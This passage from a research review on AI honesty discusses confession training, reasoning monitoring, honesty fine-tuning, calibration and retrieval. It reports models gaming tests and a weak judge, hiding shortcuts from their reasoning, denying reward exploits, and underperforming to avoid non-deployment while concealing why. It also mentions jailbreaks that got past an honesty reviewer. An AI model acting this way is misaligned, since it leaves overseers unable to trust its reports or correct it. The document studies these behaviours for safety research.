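*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50% chance of passing by fooling the tests, so cheating earns more on the task. If the model could also fool the judge of its confession half the time, confessing would still be the better policy as long as the judge accepted an honest confession more than half the time. That should often be possible, because a model that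 cheated can show exactly how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

This gives the model no reason to stop cheating. If the judge accepts honest confessions 80% of the time (an invented figure), cheating and then confessing earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 points on average. Cheating and denying it earns 1.0. An honest attempt with an honest confession earns 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The training therefore rewards honest reports about the work, whether or not the work is honest. Barak and colleagues accept that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it.

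They tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failed answers. Much as with the engineer and the overflow bug, the model learned to exploit a predictable weakness in the judge. Yet the same judge also graded the confessions, and their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Once the model confessed that a sentence had the wrong length, even a poor counter could confirm it.

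The result shows that asking for a different statement can make a weak evaluator good enough. The second negative theorem still applies, because the reward still depends on what a judge can confirm. A model could learn to confess only the faults that a judge would recognise, and a test that uses faults researchers already know how to find would not reveal this. Barak and colleagues raise a related concern, that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

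They also compared confessions from before and after training, using kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective as a result. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It sometimes admitted giving wrong answers without admitting that it had done so to stay below the limit. An evaluator would care most about this motive, which is also the hardest part of the confession to check.

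Confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it broke the rules deliberately. This is a weakness in a test of truth, because a report that everything went well is false if the model misunderstood the task. But we would expect it in a test of honesty, since a model that believes it followed the instructions and says so has made an honest mistake. A judge that penalised this report would be rewarding the model for admitting to something it did not believe.

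### A penalty on written reasoning

Confession training rewards a model for disclosing a shortcut, but Google accidentally punished such disclosure in one case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google mistakenly applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

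During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less.

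If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. By a rough estimate, the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So the 61% drop in hacking-related terms did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, and the number it mentioned probably fell by less than 61%.

The model learned to write reasoning that looked better to its evaluator, much as a simulator would. But a test like MASK could miss this change, because leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning is not a misreport.

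Barak and colleagues regard confessions as a complement to written reasoning, which they value partly because it is normally under no pressure except to be useful for the task. A monitoring model often did worse when they gave it confessions instead of the reasoning, though many of those tests were about the influence of hints, not wrongdoing. Confessions might still work if future models write reasoning that people cannot follow, and they already work for models that write no reasoning.

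### Fine-tuning for honesty

A simpler approach is to train a model directly on examples of honest answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared several techniques in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general honesty fine-tuning raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether their earlier statements were lies. This detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, even though some of the models had been trained to lie.

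This simple method produced a large gain, though about a third of the answers were still dishonest after training. The figures also depend on the models having believed the opposite of what they said, which Cooney and colleagues found doubtful for many models trained to hide a belief.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to make it harder for a model to succeed by imitating its evaluator. They reasoned that if an outsider who saw only a model's reply could have written the training examples, the easiest thing for the model to learn would be to imitate that outsider. They therefore gave the model that wrote the examples extra information:

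1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task and two system prompts. One is neutral, and the other encourages misbehaviour, for example by telling the model to avoid upsetting a student whose essay it is marking.
2. The model under study does the task with one of the prompts.
3. Claude sees replies written under both prompts, so it can tell what the prompt changed. It writes a review as if it were the model, ending in a verdict of pass or fail.
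4. Claude discards examples that do not meet the researchers' criteria, such as that the model was aware of its misbehaviour.

The researchers used these reviews to train an "honest persona", an adapter made of a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers a user, so it cannot affect the answer. They then switch it on, and the model reviews what it wrote.

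They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. One of these flaws was a preference for replies that give countries' populations in brackets.

| Who reviews the reply | Exploiting replies caught | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
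| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The model with the adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% average with a baseline of near 0%, but that baseline is only the share of exploiting replies that the model admitted to. On the measure used for the 96% average, the baseline is 50%.

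The comparison with the ordinary Llama is more informative about hidden knowledge. The ordinary Llama caught nearly half of the exploiting replies from the text alone, so many of them could be recognized without hidden knowledge. It had also not been trained to write reviews, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The reviews themselves are stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because they often named the specific invented flaws although none of the training examples mentioned them. The model must have learned about the flaws when it was trained to exploit them, and the adapter got it to report them. It could even list some of them when the researchers switched on the adapter in an empty conversation.

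It is less clear that the reviews report what the model was representing when it wrote the reply. When the adapter is on for the whole conversation, the model rereads its reply and computes new hidden states. It can use the original states if the adapter is on only for the review, but the results were worse. The best results may therefore reflect the model's knowledge of its own habits more than a record of what led to a particular reply. The researchers also trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four review instructions, so the differences between versions are somewhat uncertain.

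An honest persona can still be manipulated. In two other models, an automated attacker targeting the persona itself got harmful content past the review after about four attempts on average. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the instruction protected one model through 50 further attempts but made no difference to the other.

### Whether honesty training carries over

Training for honesty is most useful if it also works on kinds of dishonesty it did not include. Dietz and colleagues found good evidence that it can. When they left every topic related to exploiting rewards out of training, the adapter still averaged 96.0% on the Llama model. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, it was right 90.6% of the time on topics left out of training, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe.

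Invented statistics were the exception: the persona was very bad at detecting them unless the training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, the number is a bluff or an honest mistake, and the persona has no hidden belief to report. To stop false statements, developers would need to train for this case separately, perhaps by teaching the model to check whether it had remembered a figure or made it up.

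Other recent attempts have been less successful. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to recognise lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the trained detectors were barely better than models simply asked to look for lies, and larger models without this training often beat them.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a second negative result on whether true answers can teach honesty. The researchers trained models on questions such as whether a text's author was male or female. The final answer was true in some examples and false in others, sometimes openly contradicting the reasoning before it. They then tested the models on unrelated material, including politically censored topics, flattery and MASK. Training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the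 answers were true or false.

One possible explanation is that the models learned something about the format of the examples and nothing about truth. Improvement after honesty training is therefore more convincing if the same training with false answers does not produce the same improvement. Li, Phuong and Tan made a comparison of this kind and found that the content of the answers did matter.

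## Calibration: matching the record or matching inner confidence

A model that invents a statistic may not believe the figure is false, but it can still misstate how sure it is. Testers can check a stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", in two ways. Calibration compares it with how often the model is right. Faithful calibration compares it with how sure the model actually is, which researchers call its intrinsic confidence. A model can pass one check and fail the other, just as it can make a true statement that misreports what it believes.

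### Two standards for a stated confidence

To measure calibration, testers usually group answers into bins by stated confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where accuracy(b) is the share of right answers in the bin and confidence(b) is the average confidence the model stated there. Suppose a model says "90%" on 50 questions and gets 35 right, then says "50%" on another 50 and gets 25 right. It is off by 0.2 on half of the questions and by nothing on the rest, so its ECE is 0.1.

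The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins. Lower is better on both measures.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measure faithful calibration by giving each step of a model's reasoning two scores between 0 and 1. D is how decisive the words sound, and C is an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence.

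faithfulness = 1 − average of |D − C|

Now suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.9 on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right.

| The model says | Gap from the record | Faithfulness | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 |
| "60%" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 |

When a model has 90% intrinsic confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, reporting 90% is faithful but overconfident, like an honest mistake. If it reports 60% instead, it is calibrated but unfaithful, as when a model says something true that it believes is false. A user deciding how far to rely on the answer is better off hearing 60%, but someone checking whether the model reports what it thinks should want to hear 90%. The model can satisfy both only if its intrinsic confidence falls to 60%.

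### Whether repeated answers measure belief

Researchers have to estimate a model's intrinsic confidence, commonly by asking it the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree. But how often someone gives an answer is different from how sure they are of it. A person who is 60% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has no better candidate, will say "Canberra" every time.

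Agreement among a model's answers also depends on the software that picks its words. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a small model trained to forecast news events. They raised its "temperature", which makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, from 0.2 to about 1.6. The share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. It seems unlikely that the setting halved the model's belief in its forecasts. Testers can fix the temperature to make results comparable, but that doesn't tell them which temperature, if any, reveals the model's degree of belief.

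Other estimates use the model's token probabilities or hidden states. Gani and colleagues applied three estimates to the same reasoning. The table shows averages over five sets of questions for two open models.

| Estimate of intrinsic confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B: confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B: faithfulness | QwQ-32B: confidence | QwQ-32B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities combined with hidden states | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
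| How concentrated the token probabilities are | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek's model is more faithful than the other model by both estimates that use token probabilities, but slightly less faithful by agreement. Some of this comes from how the researchers scaled the estimates. The measure of concentration has no upper limit, so they divided it by 8 and capped it at 1. Dividing by a different number would have given the same models different faithfulness scores.

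Asking a model for its confidence can be just as unreliable. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Ghosh, Kumar and Garg asked five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways:

- for a number from 0 to 100
- for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost 2.

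The rank correlations between these measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models reported confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but in 26.8% of those cases they chose to pass when wrong answers lost points. A model that was 90% sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering (0.9 − 2 × 0.1), so in those cases the reported number and the decision to pass cannot both have reflected the model's confidence.

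Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities and decisions were quite consistent with each other, but mainly in the most capable models they tested. Small models may have no stable degree of belief for their words to match.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared how well three signals predicted right answers, on 842 questions that had all three. They first recalibrated the models' stated confidence, which came from the five labels. "Resolution" measures how well a signal separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, and higher is better.

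| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed close to 28%, the share of questions the models got right. Similarly, a forecaster who announced the average chance of rain every day would have an ECE of about zero but would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be rainy. So ECE should never be the only measure of calibration.

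Agreement had the best resolution and Brier score, which makes it a useful warning of errors. This supports using it for calibration more than it supports treating it as the model's degree of belief, because a model's beliefs about its own accuracy could be poor predictors of its errors.

### Doubt expressed in words

Models more often express doubt with words such as "probably" than with numbers. Gani and colleagues scored such words using another language model, which they gave examples based on how decisive people find different phrases. Training models to reason did not by itself make their wording more faithful to their inner confidence, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed on reasoning models.

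The faithfulness scores in the table above, from 0.66 to 0.78, are less impressive than they look. A model that always expressed 50% confidence would score 0.75 if its intrinsic confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the average gap would be 0.25. Like ECE, this measure can give a good score to a model whose expressed confidence never changes.

A model might also use hedges consistently but with meanings of its own. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was about 80% confident, readers could learn to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, estimating confidence from agreement between samples.

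For GPT-5, averages from one part of a dataset differed from the confidence of sentences in the rest of that dataset by 0.11, and from the confidence of sentences in other datasets by 0.26. A reader who had learned what GPT-5 meant by "perhaps" on one kind of question could not safely assume it meant the same on another.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the measurement, since agreement between samples is an uncertain guide to belief. Still, these results provide little evidence that readers can learn much from a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly".

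### What a scoring rule rewards

Much of the training for reasoning models rewards right answers and gives nothing for wrong ones. Sarfati and colleagues point out that this treats a confident error the same as a cautious wrong guess, so it can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Developers can instead use a scoring rule, which also penalises misplaced confidence.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence p after its answer, with this reward:

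- right answer: 2p − p²
- wrong answer: −p²

This equals one point for a right answer, minus the squared error from the Brier score. If the model is right with probability q, its average reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

For any given q, the reward is highest when p = q. In the example with 60% accuracy, saying 60% earns 0.36 and saying 90% earns 0.27. If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. Under the combined rule, which adds a point for a right answer, such answers earn nothing, so the model always gains by answering better.

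A person who is 90% sure expects to score 0.81 by saying 90% and only 0.72 by saying 60%, so the rule encourages them to be honest. But if a model is right 60% of the time, training favours "60%" even when its intrinsic confidence is 90%. As with the mistaken referee in the previous section, this might correct the model's belief or only its report. Training with a scoring rule therefore rewards calibration, and it rewards faithfulness only to the extent that the model's intrinsic confidence matches its record.

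The method improved calibration. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers in which the model stated a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% after. The model had also learned more than its average accuracy, because stating 36% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23 rather than 0.166.

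Guo and colleagues examined the model's hidden state at the point where the model states its confidence, to find out what training had changed. Before training, the late layers favoured a high number for both right and wrong answers. After training, they favoured lower numbers for many of the wrong ones. The hidden states changed little elsewhere, and the researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

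If that signal was the model's real confidence, its reports became more faithful as well as better calibrated. But a network can contain information about its likely errors without that information functioning as doubt. Behaviour outside the graded report would help show whether the signal was real confidence. For example, a model that had come to doubt its answers should look them up more often when it has a search tool, even if nobody asks how confident it is.

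### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame bluffing partly on how tests are scored. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

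Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The second will score higher on tests that reward guessing, so developers who select models by those tests will tend to choose it. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests will help much if all the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

They propose that a test should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with nothing lost for "I don't know". A guess is then worth

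p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, for instance, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

This removes the reward for bluffing, but it still rewards matching the record rather than matching inner confidence. At a threshold of 0.75, the earlier model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 60% would lose an average of 0.6 points per answer, although its confidence implies a gain of 0.6. Training would teach it to say "I don't know" even when its intrinsic confidence was high, unless that confidence also fell. A choice between answering and declining also rules out replies such as "probably 3 July, but I'm guessing", which could be both informative and honest.

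### Training a model to decline

Developers can also show models directly when to say "I don't know". In an early example, *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled a Llama 2 model's answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions. If the share of right answers reached a set threshold, they counted the question as known and trained the model to give one of its own right answers. Otherwise they trained it to apologise and say it could not answer.

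In another version, every sample became a training example. When asked to name the dwarf who is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*, a model might answer "Gimli" in three of ten samples. The training data would then include three copies of the question with "Gimli" as the answer and seven with the apology.

A model could satisfy this training by declining every question, so Yang and colleagues used two measures. The "prudence" score is how often the trained model declines questions that it did not answer correctly before training and still does not. The "over-conservativeness" score is how often it declines questions it used to answer correctly. They combined the two into an "honesty" score and reported that training improved it markedly.

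Their labels, however, depend on whether the model's answers are right, not on whether it believes them. If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, "I'm not able to answer" is useful and honest. But if it answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, the method also labels the question unknown. Training on that label protects the user from a falsehood, but it teaches the model to misreport its beliefs by denying that it has an answer when, by MASK's standard, it has a firm belief. To train only for honesty, developers could teach models to decline when their answers vary between attempts, but this would leave confident mistakes in place.

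Guo and colleagues tried a milder form, in which the model inserts a marker into its reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. If q is the chance of being right, the expected score is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when q is below about 57%.

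After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from a change in format, since the share of replies ending with a final answer rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

Such training might teach a model to recognize its own limits, or just to express doubt about questions that sound difficult. Ghosh and colleagues show that the second possibility is realistic. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to a question would agree with each other. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became useful. Probes at later layers did better, so the models' hidden states also held information that the classifier missed.

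As a test, developers could train a model to decline the questions that a different model gets wrong. If this worked as well as training it on its own errors, the model would have learned which questions are hard rather than what it knows. The best test would use questions on which the two models differ, because Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had an advantage in predicting its factual errors only on such questions.

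### Better-calibrated readings from hidden states

A probe can give a confidence estimate without changing what the model says. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether their forecasting model's answers would be right. In their July 2026 results, the best-calibrated probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was overconfident mainly at the top of the scale. Its forecasts at 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time.

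But the probe and the model's stated confidence were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. So the probe's lower ECE is not good evidence that the model had a more accurate belief that it didn't report. The probe had learned from past outcomes how often the model is right. A table that changed "93%" to 70% and "75%" to 44% might have lowered the ECE about as much, just as a new threshold corrected most of the errors of the model that always answered yes. If the model was in fact 93% sure, the corrected number would also be a less faithful report of its confidence than the original.

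The results for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, are better evidence of unexpressed information. The probe's AUROC was 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence, and the probe still led by 0.11 after the researchers removed replies whose reasoning already contained a probability. Rescaling the stated numbers cannot improve their order, so the hidden states here contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect.

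Sarfati and colleagues also changed the news articles in the forecasting model's prompt by removing real ones or adding a misleading one. The stated probability and the probe's estimate moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. When they removed an article that had clearly influenced the forecast, the written reasoning stayed much the same 23% of the time, but the probe's estimate usually still moved with the forecast. This is why the researchers describe the probe as a lie detector. The result can equally be evidence that the stated probability was honest, since it followed the internal change even when the written reasoning did not reflect it.

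In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar went further and used a two-stage method to change what models say about their confidence.

1. A probe reads a hidden state and estimates how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. The researchers trained it on how often the model was right in 50 attempts at each question.
2. They ask the model for its confidence and steer its hidden states until the stated number matches the probe's estimate.

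To find the steering direction, Miao and Ungar asked each question under 11 instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence replies from the average for high-confidence ones, then averaged the differences over many questions. On maths problems, steering a Mistral model along this direction raised its average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 23%. They report that the two-stage method improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

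They argue that a model's hidden states contain information about when it is likely to be wrong, but that the model does not use this information when it states its confidence. Their evidence is that the direction in the hidden states that predicts accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicts stated confidence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores if the hidden states tend to vary along both together.

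The steering experiments show that the confidence direction affects what the model says, but not that the model uses the accuracy direction for anything, which Herrmann and Levinstein would require before calling it a belief. If the model does use it, for example to decide when to check its work, steering the stated confidence to match would make the model more honest. If it doesn't, the method makes the model report an outside estimate of its accuracy, which is useful to readers but is not the model's opinion. Researchers could test this by changing the hidden state along the accuracy direction and checking whether the model declines to answer or double-checks its work more often.

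### What a guessing rate shows

A simpler figure is the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon.

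Argon's figure was higher a month earlier, at the end of September, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it as 15%. The firm revised its set of tests between the two dates, which may explain the difference.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | about 8 | about 42 | 15% | 42 |
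| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | about 19 | about 18 | 51% | 43 |

GPT-6 Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Argon but 13 more right ones, and their net scores were almost equal. Users might prefer GPT-6 Astra if they can easily check its answers, and Argon if they can't.

Even a perfectly honest and calibrated model would usually have a hallucination rate above zero. Suppose it is 60% sure of its answers to 50 questions and 20% sure of its answers to another 50. The net score deducts one point for an error, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Without bluffing, it answers the first 50, gets 20 wrong, and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 29%, or 20 errors out of the 70 questions it did not answer correctly.

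A low rate does not establish honesty either. Argon may have been able to answer some of the 42 questions it declined. A model that says it doesn't know a fact it can easily recall has misreported its knowledge, but its response still counts as a success when the rate is calculated.

To judge honesty, testers would also need to know how confident the model was in each wrong answer and how confident it sounded. A firmly stated wrong answer is an honest mistake if the model was 90% sure of it, but misrepresents the model's confidence if it was only 10% sure. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% could consist mostly of either kind.

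## Retrieval: supplying facts the model lacks or fails to recall

When a model is unsure of a fact, it can decline to answer, or the software around it can look the fact up. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant text and the model reads it before answering. Developers use retrieval mainly to make answers true. Whether the answers are also honest depends on what the model believes after reading.

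### From a question to a passage

A basic system works in four steps.

1. **Form a query.** Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, describe the simplest version, which uses the question itself.
2. **Fetch passages.** A search program ranks stored passages by how well they match the query and returns the best few. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, searched an index of about 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.
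3. **Place them in the context.** The software adds the passages to the prompt along with the question.
4. **Answer.** The model writes its reply as usual, drawing on both the passages and what it learned in training.

A retrieved passage affects the model's hidden states only while it is in the context. It doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing from the passage carries over to the next conversation.

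### Which errors a passage can mend

A passage can supply a fact the model never learned, or one it learned but fails to recall. It can also correct an outdated belief. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Argentina are the men's football world champions. This stopped being true when Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a sentence about the match can correct the model's belief.

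The benefit of retrieval depends on the search. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the same trivia questions with passages from two sources. The last two columns are shares of all questions.

| Source of passages | Right with no passages | Right with five | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool that usually contains the answer | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
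| Wikipedia index | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |

Retrieval doesn't remove a model's reasons to misreport. In the terms of the first section, it can lower b, the share of false beliefs, but it leaves m, the share of misreports, unchanged. It can even turn an honest mistake into a lie. Suppose a model writing a press release wrongly believes that a company's sales rose. If it says so, it is mistaken but honest. If the software then supplies the real figures and the model accepts them but still makes the claim, it is lying. Some of MASK's prompts set up a similar situation.

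A model can also misstate a passage without any reason to mislead. In an example from *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026), the passage gives 1980 as the year the right-to-buy scheme began, but the model answers 1979 from memory. The paper stud​ies 500 questions on which the model's memory conflicted with the passage, and converts the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. In 282 cases, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer, and in 128 of those it stayed first until the last layer.

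Ma and colleagues conclude that later layers overwrite what the model took from the passage. But a word ranking first at one layer is weak evidence that the model believes it, since other words from the passage may also rank first for a layer or two. These errors look more like failed recall than lies.

### When memory and the passage disagree

Suppose the model's memory and the retrieved passage give different answers, and exactly one is right. The model's answer is true if it matches the right source, and honest if it matches the source the model believes after reading the passage.

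| Passage | Model's answer | True? | Honest if it now believes the passage? | Honest if it still believes its memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | From the passage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right | From memory | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong | From the passage | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong | From memory | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer who checked answers only against the facts would reward a model for copying a correct passage it didn't believe. The developer would also penalise a model for sincerely stating what it believed if it had accepted a wrong passage or rejected a correct one.

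If a model says "The document gives 1979", it is making a claim about the document, so the statement can be true and honest whatever the model thinks of the date. The document and the model's memory can also both be wrong, and then choosing the better source does not help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this case among those covered by the benchmarks ConflictBank and ClashEval.

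Experiments differ widely on how often models follow a passage that contradicts what they remember. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites one experiment in which models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, and another in which they followed the passage about 96% of the time. The results probably differ because the first experiment swapped a name in a passage that otherwise still fitted the original name, while the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

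Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and paired each question with one false sentence. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence in three situations. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

| Model | False sentence, then question | After giving its own answer first | Told to use its own knowledge |
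|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Without any document, the models answered 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so following the false sentence often replaced one wrong answer with another. Models kept their answers more often for well-known subjects. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the document's false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known.

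Fouilhé and colleagues told 31 open models, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them for the capital. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. A longer, coherent passage made every model more likely to give the false answer. In the most extreme case, rewording the question changed a model's reliance on memory by at least 80 percentage points. If believing an answer means giving it consistently to neutral questions, that model had no settled belief about the capital after reading the false sentence.

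### Whether reading changes the belief or only the report

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence in the document 99% of the time by default, but only 8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Perhaps it never believed the sentence and, by default, took the question to be about what the document said. If so, its default answer misreported its belief, unless the user also understood the question that way. But the instruction also warned of errors, so the model may instead have believed the sentence until the warning gave it a reason to doubt the document. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

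Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) offer some evidence in *Task Matters* that passages do change beliefs. They first found answers that GPT-5.2 gave consistently, then gave it a passage and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 seems to have taken plausibility into account, because a model that copied whatever it read would have followed both kinds of contradiction equally often. The test counts every changed answer as an error, even though the plausible passages came from real sources and the questions had more than one acceptable answer.

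Researchers have also looked for changes in hidden states. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four small models to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage. For each statement they calculated a "truth vector" at every layer:

v = h(true reply) − h(false reply)

Here h is the hidden state just before the reply begins, and the facts determine which reply counts as true. The researchers measured how much the passage changed the direction of h and how much it increased the length of h.

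The vectors with and without the passage were almost perpendicular in the early layers, and the angle between them narrowed in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it, and in three models the angle for contradictory passages widened again in the later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a passage moved the states for true and false replies further apart on seven of eight datasets, but results for the other models were mixed.

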